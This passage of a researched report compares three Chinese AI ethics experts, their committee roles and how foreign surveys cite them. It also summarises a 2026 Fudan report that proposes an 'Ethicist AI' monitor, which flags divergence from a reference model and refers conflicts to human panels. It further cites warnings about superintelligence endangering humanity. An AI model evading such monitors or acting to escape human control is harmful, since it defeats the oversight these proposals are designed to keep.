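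For his Berggruen project, Duan planned to lead a comprehensive report on what China, given its own culture and philosophy, could learn from other societies' attitudes to facial recognition. The plan implies that regulators need to understand public attitudes, which accuracy tests don't measure. People may object to a system in a classroom even if it identifies faces correctly. But attitudes alone cannot settle whether a use is right, because a majority may accept surveillance that falls mainly on other people.

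Neither the Berggruen biography of Duan nor a shorter one from 2026 mentions a seat on a national ethics body. The nearest equivalent is his post as a deputy chair of China's Committee of Big Data Experts, which is not an ethics committee. The 2026 biography appears in a Fudan University report alongside those of other advisers, three of which list ethics committee posts. This makes the omission stronger evidence that Duan holds no such seat, though a short biography can leave things out. The 2026 biography also places Duan at two other CASS centres, one for cultural development and one for AI research, and does not mention the Institute of Philosophy.

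### The 2026 Fudan report on superintelligence

That report is by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (artificial superintelligence). Duan is one of its nine expert advisers but is not on the twelve-person writing team, so its arguments cannot be attributed to him.

Yang and colleagues argue that the usual approach to AI risk, which identifies dangers and sorts them into levels, will fail for superintelligence. They borrow from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk the idea that people live inside shared "spheres", such as a family or a nation. AI can form a new sphere with its user and change how that person thinks and feels, a danger they call "spherical risk". The Chinese edition gives the example of an American who became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot and later killed himself. His father then sued Google.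 The case shows how harm can build up over a relationship, but because it involved an existing chatbot, it is poor evidence that superintelligence needs a separate theory of risk.

They propose an "Ethicist AI" that would monitor other systems. One component would compare a model's predictions with those of a reference model and add up the differences. Once the total passed a threshold set by people, a second component would examine the conflict. If it could not resolve the conflict within its rules, it would suspend the decision and refer it to a human panel. The design goals are to catch more than 90 percent of potential moral risks and to describe more than 95 percent of conflicts clearly enough for the panel to rule on them. However, a difference from the reference model is at best an indirect sign of a moral problem.

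The list of advisers also suggests how many other people work on AI ethics in China. Cao Jianfeng, a law scholar at Shenzhen University, belongs to the AI ethics and governance committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, the field's learned society. The roboticist Chen Xiaoping has led the association's work on AI ethics through its own committee, separately from Qiu, Duan and Zeng.

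### Where the three differ

| | Qiu | Duan | Zeng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or field | Philosophy and bioethics | Physics, then philosophy of science and technology | Computer science and brain-inspired AI |
| Institution | CASS Institute of Philosophy, emeritus | CASS, at the Institute of Philosophy in 2020–21 | Chinese Academy of Sciences; Renmin University by July 2026 |
| Main AI texts | Round-table remarks; co-written essay that mentions medical AI | *The Ethical Foundation of Information Civilization*; round-table remarks | Beijing AI Principles; earlier national governance principles; UN briefing |
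| Committee seats | Bioethics posts; no known AI seat | Big data experts' committee; no national ethics seat listed | AI committee of the national ethics commission; science ministry's AI governance committee |
| International roles | UNESCO prize; Beecher Award | Berggruen fellowship; journal boards | UN, UNESCO and WHO expert groups; CnAISDA |
| Risks stressed | Harm to research participants, poor consent, mechanical review | Opaque algorithms, facial recognition | Loss of human control, military misuse, extinction |

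Qiu and Zeng agree that each technology needs its own rules, but they differ over what to do about committees. Qiu mainly objects that committees apply procedures without moral judgement, and he wants better deliberation. Zeng is more concerned with which projects they review, and would exempt low-risk AI from full review. The two remedies are compatible, since a committee with fewer projects would have more time for each. They would conflict, however, if a developer could avoid the scrutiny Qiu wants by labelling a project low-risk.

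Zeng and Qiu also give culture different weight. In his 2022 article, Zeng welcomes an ethics framework with Chinese characteristics and links the content of such a framework closely to a society's culture. Qiu distrusts cultural arguments, though he too would adapt rules to Chinese conditions. Zeng does not reject international norms, so the two differ in degree. Duan's facial recognition project is closer to Zeng's position on this point.

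Neither Qiu nor Duan discusses extinction in the texts described here, so there is no recorded dispute between them about it. Duan asks whether people can understand an algorithm before it spreads, while Zeng asks the longer-term question of why a far more capable system would protect them. The 2026 AI Ethics Measures cover Duan's concern under transparency and part of Zeng's under users' ability to intervene, but they have no separate heading for extinction.

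## How foreign observers cite Qiu, Duan and Zeng

Zeng appears in three of five surveys of Chinese AI ethics written outside China between 2020 and 2022. Duan appears in two, and Qiu in one, where his name is only in the list of references.

Three of the five cover policy and public debate. *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) examines the aims and ethics of China's 2017 national AI plan. Gal, an adviser to a United Nations panel on digital cooperation, wrote an essay on Chinese AI ethics in 2020 for Nesta, a British innovation foundation. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021) comes from MERICS, a German research institute on China. The other two, Zhu's *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (2022) and Hou's *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* ("The current state of AI ethics research in China", 2022), review academic writing in Chinese.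 Hou's survey is for Japanese readers.

| Survey | Qiu | Duan | Zeng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts and colleagues | Co-author of the 2019 *Nature* article, cited on the pressure to push regulatory boundaries | Absent | Absent |
| Gal | Absent from the account of official discussions | Absent from the account of official discussions | Drafter of the Beijing AI Principles, who explains "optimising symbiosis" |
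| MERICS | Absent | Prominent thinker, who wants ethics to address particular uses of AI and the public to have a say | Scientist, drafter and government adviser, who bases AI ethics on harmony |
| Zhu | Absent from text and references | Absent from text and references | Lead author of the Beijing AI Principles, who criticises human-centred ethics |
| Hou | Absent | Source of the idea that AI is a "quasi-subject" | Absent |

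Five works are far too few to measure influence, but they show what foreign writers cite each man for. Two later publications describe Zeng in other roles. MIRI's 2026 memo presents him as a signatory of international letters on AI risk, and Singer and colleagues (2025) present him as one of the people who built CnAISDA.

### What the surveys take from each of them

Roberts and colleagues treat medical ethics as one of the two most developed areas of China's debate on digital ethics, so Qiu's small part in their article is surprising. They cite the *Nature* article once, for the claim that international competition tempts Chinese researchers to break rules for quick success. Their main argument is that Chinese policy treats health data as a public good and puts the benefit of the group above the individual's choice. In one programme, 130 companies, including WeDoctor, agreed with local governments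 to give rural residents free check-ups. WeDoctor then used the results to train its diagnostic software without asking the patients.

Roberts and colleagues consider this unethical but suggest it may look more acceptable from a Chinese perspective, partly because of Confucian values. They cite no Chinese bioethicist on consent. Qiu insists on free consent and distrusts appeals to Chinese culture, so his views don't fit easily with their suggestion.

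MERICS also described a problem in Qiu's field without mentioning him. Drawing on two other Chinese authors, it reported that the existing ethics review committees did not cover technology firms, which develop most medical AI, and that in several provinces the committees lacked members who understood AI. More broadly, it found that companies, scholars and the public all shape Chinese AI ethics, but that few of the resulting principles had become working procedures.

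Gal and Zhu cite Zeng mainly to explain what is distinctively Chinese. Gal finds that China's principles largely match those of other countries, with harmony between people and machines as the main exception, and credits Zeng with explaining it. But Gal notes that harmony had not yet played any practical role. Zhu quotes Zeng's argument that human-centred ethics is short-sighted because future AI might become conscious or a moral agent.

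Zhu also describes how Zeng, as a member of the expert group drafting UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, proposed "harmonious symbiosis" as a core value. Several Asian and African experts and officials agreed, but other representatives would not accept the word "harmony". The final text uses the phrase "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies" and says that AI should not threaten the coexistence of humans, other living beings and the environment. This wording is better evidence of Zeng's influence than his membership of the group, though the concern for the environment could also have come from other members.

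Hou gives Duan's ideas more attention than the other surveys do. In a 2017 article that Hou summarises, Duan argued that AI only imitates the functions of an agent and has no will, self-awareness or freedom, so he called it a quasi-subject. He also thought it misleading to set AI against humanity. He saw the ethical relations as being among those who control a system, the AI together with its designer, and the ordinary user. Duan concluded that designers have duties to society as a whole, and that anyone assigning blame for harm should separate responsibility for control from responsibility for design. For example, a company that misuses a sound system would bear a different responsibility from an engineer who builds a faulty one.

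### Zhu's sample of Chinese academics

Zhu's study is the most useful check on these choices because it samples Chinese academics instead of starting from well-known names. Zhu searched CNKI, the main Chinese database of academic journals, for the phrase "AI ethics" in leading social science journals from 2011 to 2020 and found 328 articles, 289 of them from 2020 and only three from before 2019. Zhu removed 66 that were not about AI ethics and read the remaining 262 line by line, recording the issues, real cases, proposed remedies and guidelines each article discussed, and the gender and institution of its first two authors.

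Privacy was the most common issue, in 99 articles, followed by equality (95) and threats to human agency (88). The human agency category includes questions about whether AI can be a moral agent and what would happen if it overtook people. Transparency, one of Duan's main concerns, came tenth, with 37 articles.

Of the 262 articles, 166 proposed remedies. The most common proposal, in 73 articles, was for new institutions or procedures, such as ethics review committees and audits of algorithms. New laws appeared in 69, ethical principles in 52, and international cooperation, the least common, in 23. Chinese writers on AI had therefore proposed review committees before the 2022 Opinions called for them. Zhu does not trace the idea to Qiu or to anyone else.

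Only 120 articles discussed a real case, and most of the companies they discussed were foreign. Google appeared in 41 and Facebook in 32, while ByteDance, the most cited Chinese company, appeared in eight. Government uses of AI, such as facial recognition surveillance, received very little attention. Zhu suggests that scholars may avoid domestic cases to stay out of trouble, or that journals may reject articles about them.

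The articles also give a different impression of Zeng's work than foreign surveys do. Chinese scholars cited the science ministry's 2019 governance principles (21 articles) more often than the Beijing AI Principles. They cited both less often than the European Union's data protection law (43) and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics (37). Only seven of the 262 articles had an author from the natural sciences, computing or engineering, so a scientist like Zeng is unusual in this literature, partly because Zhu searched only social science journals.

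Focusing on three names also leaves out many people in the sample, whose authors came from 198 institutions. Tsinghua University published the most articles, but only 15. Zhu names five especially influential scholars: Zeng, Xue Lan, Chen Xiaoping, Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Li Renhan of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Zhu bases this list on their posts, not on the sample. Zhu adds that most of their concerns entered official guidelines because these scholars dominated the committees, but gives no drafting records to support this.

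The study has other limits. It misses articles that use the term AI "governance" instead of "ethics", as well as essays that scholars publish through company research institutes. The database also keeps adding older articles, and the same search in January 2022 returned many more articles. With so few articles from before 2019, the sample could easily miss Duan's earlier work. Zhu's text does not mention Qiu or Duan, but they may still have written some of the sampled articles, which Zhu lists in a separate supplement.

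### Qiu in the foreign press

Journalists gave Qiu a more prominent role than the AI surveys did. When the *Nature* article appeared in 2019, Cohen, a reporter for *Science*, described Qiu and his co-authors as Chinese bioethicists who wanted much tougher supervision of research in their own country. *Scientific American* also treated the article as frank criticism from within China.

The article drew this attention partly because it came out six months after He Jiankui's announcement, when foreign readers already knew about the scandal and wanted to hear what Chinese experts thought of it. It was also in English, in one of the world's best-known scientific journals. Roberts and colleagues later used it in much the same way, as an insiders' account of the pressures on Chinese researchers.

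### Why observers choose different people

Language is one reason foreign observers cite different people. Hou, who worked mainly from Chinese journal articles and news reports, profiled Chen Xiaoping most fully, summarised Duan more briefly and did not mention Zeng. Writers in English more readily cite Zeng, whose centre publishes English versions of his work. Zeng has also signed international letters, so a writer looking for Chinese support for limits on AI can find his name without reading Chinese.

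*China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022) describes Chinese policy on AI ethics as the work of a fairly stable group from government, universities and companies, led by officials. If that is right, looking for people with committee seats is a sensible shortcut to finding influential people. But knowing that a committee exists may reveal little about its work. Foreign surveys disagree on when the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence set up its ethics committee. Roberts and colleagues date it to mid-2018 and Hou to May 2019, while Gal described it in 2020 as still under discussion. The facial recognition company Megvii listed a foreign member of its ethics committee who, according to MERICS, says he never joined.

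Whom foreign observers cite probably depends most on the question they are asking. MERICS cites Jia's round table, in which both Qiu and Duan spoke, as a source for Duan's views but does not mention Qiu. It had clearly come across the discussion, so language and access cannot explain the omission. MERICS was writing about AI, and Duan had more to say about it. MIRI campaigns on extinction risk, so it found Zeng more useful than either philosopher. Roberts and colleagues were interested in national strategy and mostly discussed institutions, so they described the Beijing AI Principles without naming Zeng.

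### How to read Chinese expert statements

This kind of selection can make China seem closer to Western views on AI safety than it is. A foreign reader who looks for Chinese experts worried about extinction will find them, and may assume they speak for the country.

Shared vocabulary adds to the problem. MERICS notes that the science ministry's 2019 principles mention human rights without endorsing liberal democracy, and that "societal security" in the same text means stability as the Communist Party defines it. In a more concrete example, China said it supported a ban on autonomous weapons, but Roberts and colleagues note that its proposal covered only their use, leaving countries free to develop and produce them. The proposal also defined autonomy so narrowly that only fully autonomous weapons counted.

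Observers can disagree even about the same rule. Gal describes China's personal information standard as part of a strict system in which the authorities suspend or ban services that break the rules. Roberts and colleagues call it a voluntary standard with large exemptions for the government. Both descriptions can be accurate, since the state may punish companies for privacy violations while exempting itself.

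Foreign readers also make the opposite mistake. In *How China's Social Credit System uses public data for social governance*, Lewis (2020) found no basis for Western reports of a national score that tracks everything citizens do. The national system used blacklists without scores. The city scores Lewis studied in Xiamen and Fuzhou were voluntary and offered small benefits such as deposit-free bicycles. Only 5 percent of residents in Xiamen and 21 percent in Fuzhou had registered. Lewis was still concerned about fairness because the blacklists brought punishments beyond those set by existing law.

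The best evidence that Chinese experts mean what they say about AI risk is what they publish in Chinese for other Chinese scholars, where they have little to gain from pleasing foreigners. Hou describes several such articles. Du Yanyong proposed limiting how intelligent AI systems may become in 2016, a year before the national AI plan, so he cannot have been following it. Zhao Tingyang warned in 2018 that a superintelligence able to reflect on its own system as a whole would be like a god and a fatal danger to humanity, and he suggested building in a self-destruct program. Wang Tian'en argued in 2020 that giving AI human values would be very hard, partly because people cannot settle which values they themselves should hold. Zeng's warning about extinction has also appeared in Chinese, as the headline of a 2026 article on the news site Guancha (观察者网).

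Writers in the same literature disagree strongly. Chen Xiaoping told a Chinese trade publication that AI was unlikely to rule over humans in the short term, although people should face the long-term risk. He thought that slowing the industry because of today's problems would only delay solving them. Peng Guoxiang, a scholar of Confucian thought, argued that people fear AI because they assume it must remain a tool under human control. He thought that a conscious AI might become a friend. Quoting either Zhao or Peng as the Chinese view would be equally misleading.

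Scholars also face political pressure when they write for a domestic audience. Zhu quotes a Tsinghua law professor, Lao Dongyan, who wrote that neither the public nor the government much welcomes intellectuals who criticise society's problems. Censors later removed the article. This pressure gives scholars a reason to avoid criticising government surveillance, but much less reason to invent a fear of superintelligence. The silence on domestic cases in Zhu's sample is therefore weak evidence that scholars approve of them, while the warnings about advanced AI are probably sincere. Although MERICS is cautious about official language, it also thinks it wrong to treat all Chinese research on AI ethics as serving the state's aims.

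The scholars in Zhu's sample preferred binding law to voluntary principles, and China soon adopted a personal information law and rules on recommendation algorithms, though this does not establish that the government listened to them. Zhu leaves open whether officials were responding to public needs or tightening their control over technology companies.
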